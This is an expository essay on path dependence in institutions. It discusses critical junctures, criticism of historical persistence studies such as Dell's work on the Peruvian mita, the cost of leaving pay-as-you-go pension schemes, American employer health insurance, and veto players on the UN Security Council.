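Many historical accounts of institutions begin with a critical juncture, a short period in which several outcomes are open and the choice among them has lasting effects. Pierson distinguishes this from path dependence, which explains why the effects last. He also points out that a path can begin with a small event, so a historian who looks only at wars and revolutions may miss it.

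In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen defined a critical juncture more precisely, as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome of interest. The period must be short relative to how long its effects last, so two years of constitutional bargaining followed by forty years of stability is a good candidate.

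They add that a juncture is critical for a particular institution, not for a whole country. A war may transform a state's tax system but leave its courts unchanged. Historians should therefore name the institution, identify the people whose decisions mattered, and ask what else those people could plausibly have chosen, given what they knew and wanted at the time.

Their most useful suggestion is that a critical juncture need not produce any change. If reformers nearly succeeded but the old order survived, the outcome had still been open. Historians who define junctures by the changes that followed will leave out these near misses, and may overestimate how often openness leads to change.

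### Choosing cases because they lasted

The same problem affects research on persistence in general. Suppose a country creates ten institutions every decade, of which nine last ten years and one lasts two hundred. After two centuries, it will have nine short-lived institutions and twenty long-lived ones at any time. A political scientist who studies the existing institutions will find that about 69 per cent are long-lived, although only 10 per cent of those created were.

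Some evidence in Pierson's article partly avoids this. Theda Skocpol listed every American voluntary association, whether or not it was still large, that had ever enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population, or half that for groups open to only one sex. She found 58 since the 1830s, of which 26 were still above the threshold in the late 1990s. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above it for at least five decades and 10 were still above it in the late 1990s.

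Pierson regards this as striking continuity, and notes that a group can fall below the threshold and still have many members. But the list leaves out every association that never grew large, and 30 of the 40 oldest had dropped below the threshold. The figures alone also don't show that success reinforced itself. If each group had the same 1.5 per cent chance of falling below the line every year, at any age, about half would stay above it for fifty years. Under increasing returns, that chance should fall as a group gets older. But the rate among surviving groups could also fall with age because the weakest groups tend to drop out first.

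### Forced labour in Peru

A better design compares places that had an institution with similar places that did not. Melissa Dell did this in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010). From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish colonial government required more than 200 indigenous communities to send a seventh of their adult men to work in the silver mines of Potosí and the mercury mines of Huancavelica. This system, the *mita*, applied only inside a fixed boundary.

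Dell compared households in districts just inside this boundary with households just outside it, using only a stretch in southern Peru where the land and the population were similar on both sides. Climate and soil usually change gradually over such short distances, so a sudden difference in living standards at the boundary probably comes from the mita. Nearly two centuries after the system ended, household consumption was about 25 per cent lower in the former mita districts, and the share of children with stunted growth was about 6 percentage points higher.

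She also traced a possible cause. The colonial government had limited large estates in the mita districts because the estates would have competed with the mines for workers. Estates grew outside the boundary, and their owners had the influence to obtain roads. The former mita districts are still less well connected by road, and more of their people are subsistence farmers.

This design avoids the criticism that cases were chosen because they persisted, since the two sides of the boundary could have turned out to be equally poor. But a study like this depends on separating the effect of the boundary from everything else that varies from place to place.

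### Kelly's challenge to persistence studies

The economic historian Morgan Kelly has argued since 2019 that many such studies fail to do this. Conley and Kelly (2024) make the most recent version of the argument in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, which the *Journal of International Economics* published in 2025. Their criticism concerns the t-statistic, an estimated effect divided by a measure of its uncertainty. If observations are independent and there is no real effect, chance produces a t-statistic above about 2 or below about −2 only 5 per cent of the time. Persistence studies often report values of 4 or 5.

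Neighbouring towns resemble each other, so data on 250 towns may contain no more information than data on a much smaller number of unrelated ones. Many characteristics also change steadily from north to south or from coast to interior, and any two that do so will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

Conley and Kelly showed the first problem by scattering 250 imaginary towns over a square and giving each a "historical variable" and a "modern outcome". They generated the two separately, so neither could have influenced the other, but they gave neighbouring towns similar values. Using a common method that ignores this similarity, they found t-statistics above 2 in 38 per cent of their simulations and above 4 in 8 per cent. T-statistics of 4.4 or more were as rare as the method assumes those of 2 or more to be.

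They then retested one leading result from each of 30 published studies. Adding simple controls for location made ten of the results statistically insignificant at the 5 per cent level. Only two of the 30 remained significant in a stricter test, which used a more flexible map of regional trends and treated only a few large blocks of territory, usually four, as independent of one another.

Dell's was among those that did not. Her original p-value, the chance of an estimate that large if the mita had no effect, was 0.001. It rose to 0.32 with the simple controls and was 0.19 in the stricter test. In another check, Conley and Kelly simulated living standards as a regional trend plus noise, with no effect of the mita. When they applied Dell's original method to this simulated data, about 13 per cent of the simulations gave a result at least as strong as hers.

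Still, failing this test doesn't mean that the effect is absent. With only four independent blocks, a t-statistic has to exceed 3.2 to be significant, and many real effects would fall short of that. The mita districts also form one continuous area, so flexible controls for regional trends may absorb part of any effect the mita had. Dell's design was meant to avoid this problem by looking for a sudden change at the boundary. Conley and Kelly also retested only one regression, not her whole study, and they insist that they have not disproved any individual finding. They write that the legacy of history may be very large or trivial, and that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

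Dell's own results support the same conclusion. When she controlled flexibly for latitude and longitude, she still estimated roughly the same loss of consumption, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out no loss. She based her conclusion on more precise estimates that controlled for distance to the boundary or to Potosí. A reader who trusts those simpler controls has good reason to believe that the mita made people poorer. Otherwise, a loss of about 25 per cent is plausible but very uncertain.

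Careful design doesn't seem to make studies of this kind more reliable as a group. *Understanding Persistence*, a 2020 version of Kelly's argument that covers 25 studies, found that simple checks for regional trends typically cut the estimated effects by more than half. Studies with credible strategies for isolating a cause tended to do no better than naive comparisons.

Even if Dell's estimate is exactly right, it concerns the effects of the mita, which was not itself locked in, since Spain abolished it in 1812. A difference in landholding and roads may have lasted, but it would be path dependent in the narrow sense only if having few roads in one decade made a district less likely to get them in the next. Testing this would require following the same districts through the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and comparing how quickly each side of the boundary gained roads as its farms and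 markets grew.

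## Public pensions and the cost of changing course

Following Peru's districts through two centuries would take a great deal of archival work. It is easier to check whether a public pension becomes less attractive to leave over time, because anyone can estimate the cost of leaving in any year of the scheme.

A pay-as-you-go pension system uses contributions from today's workers to pay today's retirees, while a funded system invests workers' contributions to pay for their own retirement. Myles and Pierson (2001), in *The New Politics of the Welfare State*, argue that a country's options for reform depend mainly on how far it has already developed a pay-as-you-go system.

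Most rich democracies had good reasons to choose pay-as-you-go pensions after the Second World War. Such a scheme can raise pensions as fast as the country's total wages grow, so wage growth works like a rate of return. In Canada, total real wages grew by 5.1 per cent a year in the 1960s, while real interest rates were 2.4 per cent. Politicians could also start paying pensions immediately to people who had contributed very little. By the early 1990s, Canada's total real wage growth had fallen to zero and real interest rates were 4.6 per cent, so a finance minister starting from scratch would probably have chosen a funded scheme. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, this is at worst second-degree path dependence, since few people in 1960 could have foreseen the change.

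### Paying twice

Suppose every worker earns 2,000 a month and pays 10 per cent of it, or 200, in pension contributions. With two workers for each retiree, a retiree gets 400. The government then decides that workers should put their 200 into their own accounts. Today's retirees still need their 400, so each worker has to pay 200 for them and save another 200 for herself. She gives up 20 per cent of her wage but will get only one pension. Myles and Pierson call this the double-payment problem.

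The second payment shrinks slowly, because the government also owes something to workers who have already contributed. Suppose people work for 40 years and then live for another 20, and each year of contributions earns a pension of half a per cent of the wage. If the government honours these promises but makes no new ones, the old scheme costs 10 per cent of wages at first, 7.5 per cent after 20 years and 5 per cent after 30. The cost reaches zero only after 60 years.

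The government could borrow the money for the old pensions instead of taxing workers twice. If a worker's pension fund is the lender, her 200 still goes to a retiree, but taxpayers now owe the fund 200 plus interest. At a real interest rate of 2 per cent, they can repay the 200 or pay 4 a year for ever, which has the same value today. Borrowing therefore spreads the cost over later taxpayers without reducing it. If the fund buys shares instead of government bonds, the government owes just as much to somebody else.

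The total bill depends on how old the scheme is when the government closes it. In the same example, if we ignore interest, closing it after 7 years leaves pension promises worth about 70 per cent of one year's total wages. If it closes after 50 years, they are worth almost three times a year's total wages. The total then nearly stops growing, because the scheme pays off old promises about as fast as it makes new ones. Real schemes can reach this point sooner if they give early retirees more than their contributions have earned.

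### Young schemes and mature ones

Britain's State Earnings-Related Pension Scheme (SERPS) began collecting contributions in 1978. Seven years later, Margaret Thatcher's government proposed closing it. John Major, then a junior minister, told Parliament in 1986 that "every year of delay leaves people clocking up expensive rights".

SERPS was already too expensive to close quickly. The Labour Party objected, but so did the Treasury, the large insurance companies and the Confederation of British Industry, which represents employers. The insurers and employers feared that the double payment would mean higher contributions, lower benefits or both. The government withdrew the plan and cut SERPS instead. The 1986 reform reduced the pension from 25 to 20 per cent of qualifying earnings, based the calculation on average lifetime earnings rather than the best 20 years, and halved the share that a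 widow or widower could inherit (Pierson, 1992, *“Policy Feedbacks” and Political Change*).

The government also offered people incentives to move to private pensions, and by 1991 two-thirds of workers had opted out of SERPS. The National Audit Office expected that by 1993 the incentives would have cost £5.9 billion more in lost taxes than they saved on SERPS, so taxpayers were covering much of the second payment.

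In the United States, Social Security was almost five decades old when Ronald Reagan became president in 1981. His administration favoured private provision, as Thatcher's did, but advocates of replacing Social Security with private accounts had little influence. Both parties negotiated the 1983 reform with business and labour representatives, and it raised contributions and taxed some benefits. By the late 1990s, a booming stock market and a budget surplus had made private accounts more popular, but Myles and Pierson still expected at most a small shift towards them. President George W. Bush campaigned for such accounts in 2005, when his party controlled both houses of Congress, but neither house voted on them.

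Germany's public pension scheme dates from the nineteenth century. Forecasters expected contributions to rise from 22 per cent of wages in 2000 to 36 per cent in 2030, and reforms in the 1990s were meant to hold them near 22 per cent. Under a 1997 law, the pension of an average worker with 45 years of contributions would have fallen from 70 to 64 per cent of earnings as people lived longer. Helmut Kohl's government passed the law despite opposition from the unions and the Social Democrats. The Social Democrats suspended the planned reduction after winning the 1998 election, but introduced a similar adjustment in 2004. Germany kept its pay-as-you-go scheme throughout, but young workers can expect considerably less from it than their parents got.

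New Zealand provides a useful check because its young scheme was funded. A Labour government set it up by a 1974 law, and the next government ended it in 1976 after nine months of operation. The replacement, a pension paid from taxes, gave retirees full benefits immediately. Even though the old scheme was funded, it was easy to end because it was so new that hardly anyone had built up savings worth defending.

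### Promises and pressure groups

An old scheme involves more promises than a new one, but it also has more pensioners with more to lose, and they may be better organised. In 1980 public pensions replaced 66 per cent of a typical couple's earnings in the United States and 47 per cent in Britain. American pensioners also had a powerful lobby, the American Association of Retired Persons, while British pensioners had a weak one. The promises, the lobby or both could therefore explain the contrast between the two countries.

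The British case helps to separate the effect of accrued promises from that of pensioner lobbying. Insurance companies stood to sell more private pensions if SERPS closed, and the employers' confederation wasn't usually a strong defender of public welfare. Both opposed closure anyway because of the cost of the transition. Since the pensioner lobby was so weak, the accrued promises must account for a large part of the government's retreat.

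Myles and Pierson list six countries, including Canada and Sweden, that had begun to withdraw flat-rate pensions from richer retirees since the early 1980s. No country had managed to do this with pensions based on past earnings. Retirees can vote and protest in either case, but people with earnings-based pensions have individual records of contributions and tend to regard the pensions as their property.

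Organised groups matter more when a government wants to adjust a scheme it intends to keep. In Italy, Silvio Berlusconi's government tried to reform pensions without the unions' agreement in 1994 and failed. The next government succeeded in 1995 after the unions agreed to its plan and their members approved it in a vote. The pension promises Italy had already accrued can hardly have changed in a year, so they don't explain the difference. The two plans differed, but union consent was clearly important. In France, too, a government passed a pension reform with union acquiescence in 1993, and another failed without it in 1995.

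The promises therefore explain most of the difficulty of replacing a mature scheme, while organised groups have more influence over whether a cut passes and who bears it. The two causes are partly linked, because government policy helped to create one of the groups that later defended it. Pierson notes that the American pensioners' association attracted members by selling insurance to fill gaps in Medicare, the public health programme for older people.

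### Chile's expensive exit

Chile replaced a mature pay-as-you-go system in 1981, when it was a dictatorship. Myles and Pierson's argument suggests that such a change would be almost impossible in a democracy. *Reversing Pension Privatization* (Ortiz, Durán-Valverde and colleagues, 2018), a paper for the International Labour Organization (ILO), describes how General Pinochet's military government made the change without public discussion while Congress was suspended. Workers had to save in individual accounts run by private companies. Employers stopped contributing but had to raise wages by 11 per cent, and the armed forces kept their own public pensions.

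The dictatorship could silence opponents of the reform, but it still had to pay for the transition. It continued to pay existing pensions and gave workers bonds for what they had earned under the old system. In 2010, almost thirty years later, the transition still cost 4.7 per cent of GDP. We would expect the cost to last this long based on the worked example, in which half of the original annual cost remains after 30 years.

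The accounts produced low pensions for many people. A presidential commission in 2015 projected that the typical pension would replace only about 15 per cent of earnings. Pension Policy International links discontent with the system to a large protest movement and to the mass withdrawal of pension savings during the COVID-19 pandemic. Even so, Congress debated a new reform for more than two years before approving it in January 2025, according to *Minuta Reforma Previsional*, a Chilean government note from the Subsecretaría de Previsión Social.

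That reform keeps the individual accounts, into which workers still pay 10 per cent of their wages. Employers' contributions are due to rise in stages to 8.5 per cent by 2033. Of this, 4.5 percentage points are to go to individual accounts, 1.5 to a fund with a protected return and 2.5 to social insurance, according to The Rio Times' *Chile's Pension Reform*. But of the first 1 per cent, which employers began paying in August 2025, 0.9 percentage points go to the public fund and 0.1 to the accounts (the law firm DLA Piper, 2025).

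Retirees can therefore benefit before the new contributions accumulate. From January 2026, those who qualify get a monthly supplement for each year they contributed. Lockton's *Chile introduces major changes to its pension system* puts the maximum at 2.5 of Chile's inflation-linked accounting units, about 98,000 pesos at June 2025 values. Chile has brought back an element of pay-as-you-go by collecting extra money from employers rather than taking it from the accounts, so it has in effect accepted a small, permanent version of the double payment.

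### Why going back was easier

Ortiz and colleagues count 30 countries that privatised all or part of their compulsory public pensions between 1981 and 2014. Fourteen were in Latin America, fourteen in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, and two in Africa. Eighteen of the 30 had reversed course by 2018, and the paper concludes that privatisation failed.

The ILO had opposed privatisation from the beginning, and its definition of a reversal is broad. According to the paper's table, only nine of the 18 countries ended their individual accounts, while the other nine kept them in a smaller or different form. Bulgaria is on the list because it cancelled a planned increase in contributions to the accounts, and Kazakhstan because the state took over managing them. So 21 of the 30 countries still had individual accounts in some form.

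Nine terminations is still a lot, and some happened very quickly. Argentina ended its accounts between October and December 2008, and Hungary planned and carried out its reversal between April and December 2010. The double-payment problem helps explain this speed, because it works in the government's favour when a country goes back to pay-as-you-go. Once a worker's 200 returns to the public scheme, the government can use it to pay a retiree the same month and no longer has to borrow that amount. If the government also takes over her account, it gets her past savings. In return it owes her a pension, but most of that is due decades later, and official debt figures usually leave it out.

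Governments were often short of money when they reversed course. Argentina took over about $25.5 billion in savings during the global financial crisis. Hungary was trying to meet the European Union's deficit limit of 3 per cent of GDP. Poland faced the same limit and had borrowed to pay for its transition, which cost a total of 14.4 per cent of its 2012 GDP between 1999 and 2012. In 2011 Poland cut the contribution to private accounts from 7.3 to 2.3 per cent of wages, and in 2014 it moved the funds' government bonds to the public pension institution.

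The accounts also had few enthusiastic defenders. The financial crisis had reduced their value, and fees were high. In Argentina, administrative costs had reached half of all contributions in 2002. But the number of reversals is weak evidence that the accounts served pensioners badly, because reversal gave governments immediate relief and would have tempted a government in financial trouble even if the accounts had been well run.

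Chile's accounts may have been harder to abolish because they were older and much larger. They held savings worth about 70 per cent of GDP in 2016, compared with about 15 per cent in Hungary just before its reversal. Age can't be the whole explanation, because Peru introduced accounts only a year before Argentina did and still had them in 2018, although by then it let people withdraw almost everything at retirement.

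### What a continuing obligation does

A government that closes a pension scheme still owes pensions for decades and loses the contributions that used to pay for them, whereas the price of an old factory is a sunk cost. A pension scheme also doesn't wear out as a factory does, because each month's contributions pay for pensions promised earlier and entitle the contributors to pensions of their own.

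The government owes the existing pensions whether it keeps the scheme or closes it, so the debt alone doesn't make pay-as-you-go the better system. The choice does affect who pays and when. Under pay-as-you-go, each generation pays the pensions of the one before it and relies on the next to pay its own. To close the scheme, either some generation has to pay without being repaid in the same way, or the government has to turn the promises into ordinary debt and collect taxes to service it.

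A high cost of leaving a pay-as-you-go pension system doesn't prove that the system has an inefficiency that could be remedied. If later workers would gain from a funded system only because workers during the transition paid twice, fully compensating the transitional workers would use up the gain. A net gain would have to come from something else, such as lower administrative costs or people choosing to work longer, and a government can often achieve those by adjusting its existing scheme.

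Pay-as-you-go pensions are nevertheless path dependent in the narrow sense while they are young, because every year of contributions makes closure more expensive. The cost levels off at maturity, but by then it is high enough to keep most democracies from trying to exit quickly. A government can still exit slowly by making no new promises to young workers and paying off existing ones as they fall due. In the worked example this takes 60 years, and every government elected in that time would have to keep to the plan.

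## American employer health insurance and the growth of vested interests

American companies usually buy health insurance for their workers a year at a time. A company that drops its plan doesn't owe benefits for decades afterward, as a government does when it closes a pension scheme. Even so, employers have been the main source of private health insurance in the United States since the 1940s. Presidents Truman and Clinton both failed to get Congress to change that, because they faced groups that gained from the existing arrangement and could defend it.

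### Wartime controls, unions and the tax code

Early in the twentieth century, few Americans wanted health insurance. An Illinois commission found in 1919 that sickness cost workers about four times as much in lost wages as in medical bills. Few companies would sell it, because they feared that people who expected to be ill would buy the most insurance, a problem known as adverse selection. Thomasson's *Health Insurance in the United States* describes how hospitals got around this problem. In 1929 a group of Dallas teachers arranged to pay Baylor University Hospital $6 a year each for up to 21 days of care. Such a group includes healthy people as well as sick ones, and an employer can collect the premiums from wages. Similar hospital plans spread under the name Blue Cross, and commercial insurers followed once they saw that the method worked.

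The usual story is that the Second World War then made employer insurance the norm. Congress limited wage rises in 1942 but let employers offer insurance, so firms short of workers could compete by offering health plans. A 1943 ruling exempted workers from income tax on premiums their employer paid directly to a commercial insurer for a group plan.

Dobbin (1992), in *The Origins of Private Social Insurance*, found that the dates don't fit this explanation. The number of employees with group health or accident insurance rose from 3.5 million in 1939 to 6.5 million in 1943 and 7 million in 1946. About six-sevenths of the growth therefore came before the exemptions could have had much effect. Firms could also avoid the wage controls by promoting people to a higher grade of the same job, and by 1943 three in five were doing so. Industries with the highest labour turnover were no more likely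 than others to offer health insurance in 1946.

However, much of the insurance in Dobbin's figures paid workers a daily sum while they were ill rather than paying their hospital bills. About 32 million people had hospital insurance by 1945, many of them through Blue Cross, and his figures probably leave out much of this coverage. The figures therefore weaken the wartime explanation but don't disprove it.

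Union bargaining can't explain the wartime growth either. Among the large firms in Dobbin's 1946 data, 81 per cent had unions and 67 per cent offered health insurance, but only 4 per cent had a union contract that included any insurance. Employers often introduced plans to keep unions out or to placate them, and denied that they had to negotiate over benefits. The National Labor Relations Board ruled against them in the Inland Steel case of 1948. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who Stunted the Welfare State?* reports that in 1949 a government board dealing with a national steel strike rejected the union's wage demands but accepted its demands for pensions and health insurance.

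Klein (2020), in *The Politics of Economy Security*, attributes the unions' interest in health benefits to the New Deal's promotion of security, not to wartime rules. She also describes how rural residents, women's groups and doctors experimented with non-profit schemes that would have been independent of employers, so employer insurance was not the only option at the time.

The 1943 tax ruling didn't cover plans run by unions or employers' contributions to individual policies, and later rulings seemed to contradict one another. In 1954 Congress wrote a much broader exemption into the tax code. A worker who pays 20 per cent tax on each extra dollar keeps $80 of a $100 raise, but if her employer spends the $100 on her insurance, she gets the full value.

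*The Importance of Group Coverage* (Thomasson 2000) estimates the effect of the new law by comparing national surveys of about 2,200 households each from 1953 and 1958. The share of households that could join a group plan rose from 48 to 67 per cent, and the share with any health insurance rose from 63 to 76 per cent. Changes in households' jobs, incomes and other characteristics explained all but 10.7 percentage points of the rise in access to group plans. Access to a group plan made a household about 51 percentage points more likely to have insurance. Multiplying these two figures shows that the unexplained rise in access added 5.5 points to coverage, or 41 per cent of the predicted rise.

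Thomasson treats this as an upper limit. The calculation counts the whole unexplained rise in access as an effect of the tax law, although unions were also using their new right to bargain, and the surveys had no comparison group unaffected by the law. She also found that households with higher tax rates were not significantly more likely to have insurance, though in 1958 they bought more coverage. The law probably worked mainly by encouraging employers and unions to set up plans, rather than by persuading individual families to buy insurance.

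### How the plans gained defenders

Policy feedback occurs when a policy changes later politics, often by creating or strengthening groups that then defend it. Employer insurance gained defenders as it grew. Commercial insurers sold almost no health insurance before 1920. By 1951 they had 41.5 million people in hospital plans, slightly more than Blue Cross and its sister organisation Blue Shield, and they stood to lose that business if the government insured everyone. By 1958 nearly 75 per cent of Americans had private health insurance. Anyone proposing a public system had to persuade most of these people that they would be better off giving up that insurance.

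Feedback can also work through prices. Suppose that 80 healthy people cost an insurer 50 each and 20 sick people cost 300 each, so the average cost is 100. Employers then insure 60 of the healthy people and 10 of the sick, at an average cost of 86. The average for the 30 people left to buy insurance on their own rises to 133, even before any of the healthy ones decide that insurance is too expensive. As workplace plans spread, being without one becomes worse, so the system is path dependent in the narrow sense.

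But some of the system's defenders predated it. Doctors, pharmacists and insurers opposed proposals for compulsory state insurance before 1920, the insurers because they wanted to protect their trade in burial policies. Samuel Gompers, the leader of the American Federation of Labor, testified against social insurance in 1916 because he thought unions won members by providing benefits themselves. In the 1930s doctors began to organise the prepaid plans that became Blue Shield, partly to head off compulsory insurance. These groups helped shape private insurance, and its growth then gave some of them much more to defend.

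Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, stresses that government policy extensively supports and shapes private benefits such as employer health insurance. He reports that, after adjusting for taxes, subsidised and regulated private benefits made up more than a third of American social spending in 1995. The tax exemption for health insurance alone reduced federal revenue by $90 billion in 1994, but it appears in the tax code rather than as government spending.

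### Three attempts at reform

In 1949 Truman wanted national health insurance for everyone. Clinton's 1993 plan would have required employers to contribute and moved most people into regional purchasing groups. Barack Obama proposed to leave most employer plans alone and extend insurance to people who had none.

| Group | What it stood to lose | 1949 | 1993–94 | 2009–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | Premium income | Opposed national insurance | Smaller insurers paid for television advertisements against the plan | Backed a duty to buy insurance, fought a public plan, then funded advertising against the bill |
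| Employers | Control over a benefit that attracts workers, or money if the law made them pay | Opposed national insurance | Small firms fought the duty to contribute, and larger ones withdrew early support | The Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill |
| Doctors | Freedom to set fees | Paid for a national campaign against the bill | Supported wider coverage but resisted limits on spending | Their main association endorsed the bill |
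| Insured workers | Untaxed insurance that many of them liked | Unions backed national insurance but also bargained for private plans | Unions backed the plan, while many insured voters came to fear it | Unions got a tax on expensive plans postponed |

The American Medical Association charged each member $25 to fight the 1949 bill. The reform of the early 1990s never reached a final vote in either house of Congress. Hacker attributes its defeat to a concerted campaign by affected interests and political conservatives, but leaves open whether the reform was badly handled or doomed from the start.

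Obama's reform became law in 2010. It expanded Medicaid, the public programme for poor people, and set up marketplaces where people without employer insurance could buy subsidised policies. It also included a tax on the most expensive employer plans, which many economists supported but unions and employers disliked. Congress postponed the tax repeatedly and repealed it in 2019, before anyone had paid it. The marketplaces and the Medicaid expansion survived. The repeal is good evidence that the defenders of employer insurance still had influence, because the tax was one of the few parts of the law that directly threatened existing plans.

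### Why a small group can beat a large one

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a few people with much to lose often defeat many people with little to gain. Everyone on a side benefits if that side wins, whether or not they helped, so each person has an incentive to leave the work to others. This incentive is stronger in a large group, where each member gets only a tiny part of the total benefit.

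Suppose a reform would save 100 million people $20 each and cost 100 companies $10 million each. The gains are $2 billion and the losses $1 billion, so the reform is worth making. Suppose also that each dollar spent lobbying for or against the reform changes its chance of passing by one in five million. A company that spends a dollar opposing it gets an expected return of $10 million divided by 5 million, or $2. A citizen who spends a dollar supporting it gets $20 divided by 5 million, or four ten-thousandths of a cent. The citizen's dollar has an expected benefit of $400 to the 100 million people together, but none of them has a selfish reason to spend it.

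A large group can overcome this problem by offering members something that non-members don't get. Olson's examples included the American Medical Association, which attracted doctors with its journals and help defending against malpractice suits. It could then use their membership fees for lobbying.

The argument explains the influence of insurers and doctors better than that of insured workers, who are a majority of the population. Many of these workers were afraid of losing the coverage they already had. Hacker, following Pierson, describes a combined problem in which reform imposes concentrated costs in return for diffuse gains, and the programmes to be changed are also popular.

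None of this shows that employer insurance is a remediable inefficiency. Critics say that it discourages people from changing jobs and that the tax exemption leads them to buy too much insurance. But group plans also cover people whom insurers might refuse as individuals. In one simulation that Thomasson cites, ending the exemption cut total premiums by 7.5 per cent if demand responded weakly to price and by 16.7 per cent if it responded more strongly. Published estimates of that response cover a much wider range than the two values simulated. The Congressional Research Service also warns in *The Tax Exclusion for Employer-Provided Health Insurance* (2011) that the effect of repeal on employer plans is hard to predict, because employers have other reasons to offer them.

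### How the system changed without being replaced

Employer insurance has lasted but changed a great deal. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen's *Beyond Continuity* (2005) and Thelen's later work with James Mahoney distinguish several ways institutions change gradually, four of which apply to American health insurance.

Layering adds a new policy on top of an old one and changes how the old one works. In 1965 Congress created Medicare for people 65 and older, while most workers stayed in employer plans. Medicare removed some of the most expensive patients from the private market and made it easier to keep relying on employers for everyone else. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 added another layer by creating insurance marketplaces.

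Drift occurs when rules stay the same but their effects change because nobody updates them. The law left most employers free to decide whether to offer insurance. As medical costs rose, coverage fell sharply among lower-paid workers, although Congress had not voted to take anything away from them. Hacker considers blocking an update a form of policymaking, so he counts the defeat of reform in 1994 as a significant change. Farrell (2005) concludes in *Layering and Drift* that supporters of public programmes shouldn't feel safe just because the American system makes those programmes hard to abolish.

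Drift can also create pressure for reform. In *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, Galvin and Hacker (2020) argue that drift mobilises the people it hurts, who then have to work around the old policy because it is still in place. They count health care as a case where drift eventually led to major legislation. Their argument fits the 2010 law, which helped people whom employer plans had left out but kept those plans.

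Conversion means using existing rules for a new purpose. In 1974 Congress passed the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, mainly to protect pensions. The act also overrides many state laws on employee benefits, and large employers found they could avoid state insurance rules by paying medical claims themselves instead of buying insurance. Most workers with employer coverage are now in plans funded this way. Hacker uses the same act to illustrate drift, and Galvin and Hacker acknowledge that drift and conversion often overlap.

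Displacement, in which new rules replace old ones, has changed how insurers set prices but has not happened to employer insurance as a whole. Blue Cross originally charged healthy and sick groups the same premium. Commercial insurers offered healthier groups a lower price and won their business. Blue Cross plans eventually began to price by risk as well.

Some reformers hoped layering would lead to displacement. Good Authority's *Hacker on healthcare and institutional change* discusses Hacker's proposal for a public plan alongside employer insurance. If the public plan controlled costs better, more people would join it over time, and the country could move away from employer plans without upheaval. Insurers opposed a public plan in 2009, and Congress left it out of the final law.

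Mahoney and Thelen expect layering and drift where opponents can easily block new laws, and displacement and conversion where they can't. The American case mostly fits, since the largest changes have been layering and drift. The 1974 act is an exception, but employers could convert it to a new use without another law from Congress.

### The subsidies that ended in 2025

The Census Bureau found that employer plans covered about 54 per cent of Americans in 2024, while about 8 per cent had no insurance. Far fewer people used the marketplaces, where about 24 million signed up for 2025. Most of them received subsidies, which Congress had increased in 2021. It later extended the increase to the end of 2025.

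Democrats demanded another extension that autumn, and the dispute led to a 43-day government shutdown. In December a three-year extension won 51 votes in the Senate but needed 60. The extra subsidies ended on schedule, leaving the smaller subsidies from the 2010 law. The House then passed a three-year extension in January 2026.

Some people in the marketplaces faced thousands of dollars a year in extra premiums, and insurers and hospitals lobbied to keep the extra subsidies. But the subsidies had an end date, so their supporters needed a new law to extend them, while opponents only had to block it. The tax exemption for employer insurance has no end date, so the same Senate rule usually helps its defenders.

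## The United Nations Security Council and rules that are hard to amend

Changing the permanent membership of the United Nations Security Council requires the consent of all five permanent members, the governments that benefit most from the present rules. By contrast, the supporters of the marketplace subsidies fell nine votes short in the Senate, and any nine more senators would have been enough.

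The Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise the use of force, and every UN member has agreed to carry out its decisions. Article 23 of the United Nations Charter gives permanent seats to China, France, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain and the United States. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, elects ten more members for two-year terms. Under Article 27, a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, including the "concurring votes" of the permanent members unless the matter is procedural. Any permanent member can therefore veto a non-procedural proposal by voting against it.

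Article 108 of the UN Charter gives each of the Security Council's five permanent members a veto over changes to the Charter itself. Two-thirds of the General Assembly must adopt an amendment, and two-thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members, must then ratify it. Under Article 109, two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine Council members can call a conference to review the Charter, and no single government can stop them. All five permanent members would still have to ratify any changes the conference proposed, and the UN has never held one.

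According to *Why is change so slow?* (Hosli and Dörfler, 2017), the great powers insisted on the veto in 1945 so that smaller states could never outvote them. Germany and Japan were then enemy states, and most of Africa was under colonial rule. Germany, Japan and the colonized countries had no say in who would hold the permanent seats, and they now need the permanent members' consent to change who holds them.

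### The logic of veto players

A veto player is anyone who must agree before the status quo can change. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) uses this idea to compare how easily different political systems can change their policies.

Suppose three governments must all agree on a single percentage of their budgets to pay into a common fund. One wants 2 per cent, another 5 and the third 9, and each prefers whichever figure is closer to its own. If the present figure is 7, the government that wants 9 will reject any cut, and the other two will reject any increase. No figure from 2 to 9 can be changed, because any change would move it further from what at least one government wants. A figure of 12 could be changed, since all three would prefer anything between 6 and 12.

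A fourth veto holder that wants 6 makes no difference, because at least one of the others would already reject any change it would reject. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". But if the fourth veto holder wants 11, the stuck range expands to 2 through 11. Agreeing on a replacement for 12 also becomes harder, since only figures between 10 and 12 are now better for everyone. The effect of a new veto therefore depends on how far outside the existing range its holder's preference lies.

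Taking the veto away from the government that wants 9 would narrow the stuck range to between 2 and 5. But if the figure is 7, that government knows the others would lower it once they could, so it has no reason to give up its veto.

Governments sometimes give up vetoes. In 1987 the members of the European Community, each of which had been able to block new laws, accepted majority voting on much of the legislation for a single market. Tsebelis reports that hundreds of laws followed and that the members completed the market within five years. Each government lost its veto, but no other government could block a law it wanted by voting alone against it. The five permanent members could in principle make the same trade, but losing a vote on war or sanctions could harm a government far more than losing one on product standards.

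### The enlargement of 1965

The permanent members have agreed to enlarge the Council once. By late 1963 the UN had more than twice its original 51 members, mainly because former colonies had joined. On 17 December the Assembly adopted an amendment that increased the number of elected Council members from six to ten, and the Council's total membership from 11 to 15. The vote was 97 to 11, with four abstentions. Among the permanent members, only China voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. Yet all five had ratified the amendment by 31 August 1965, when it came into force.

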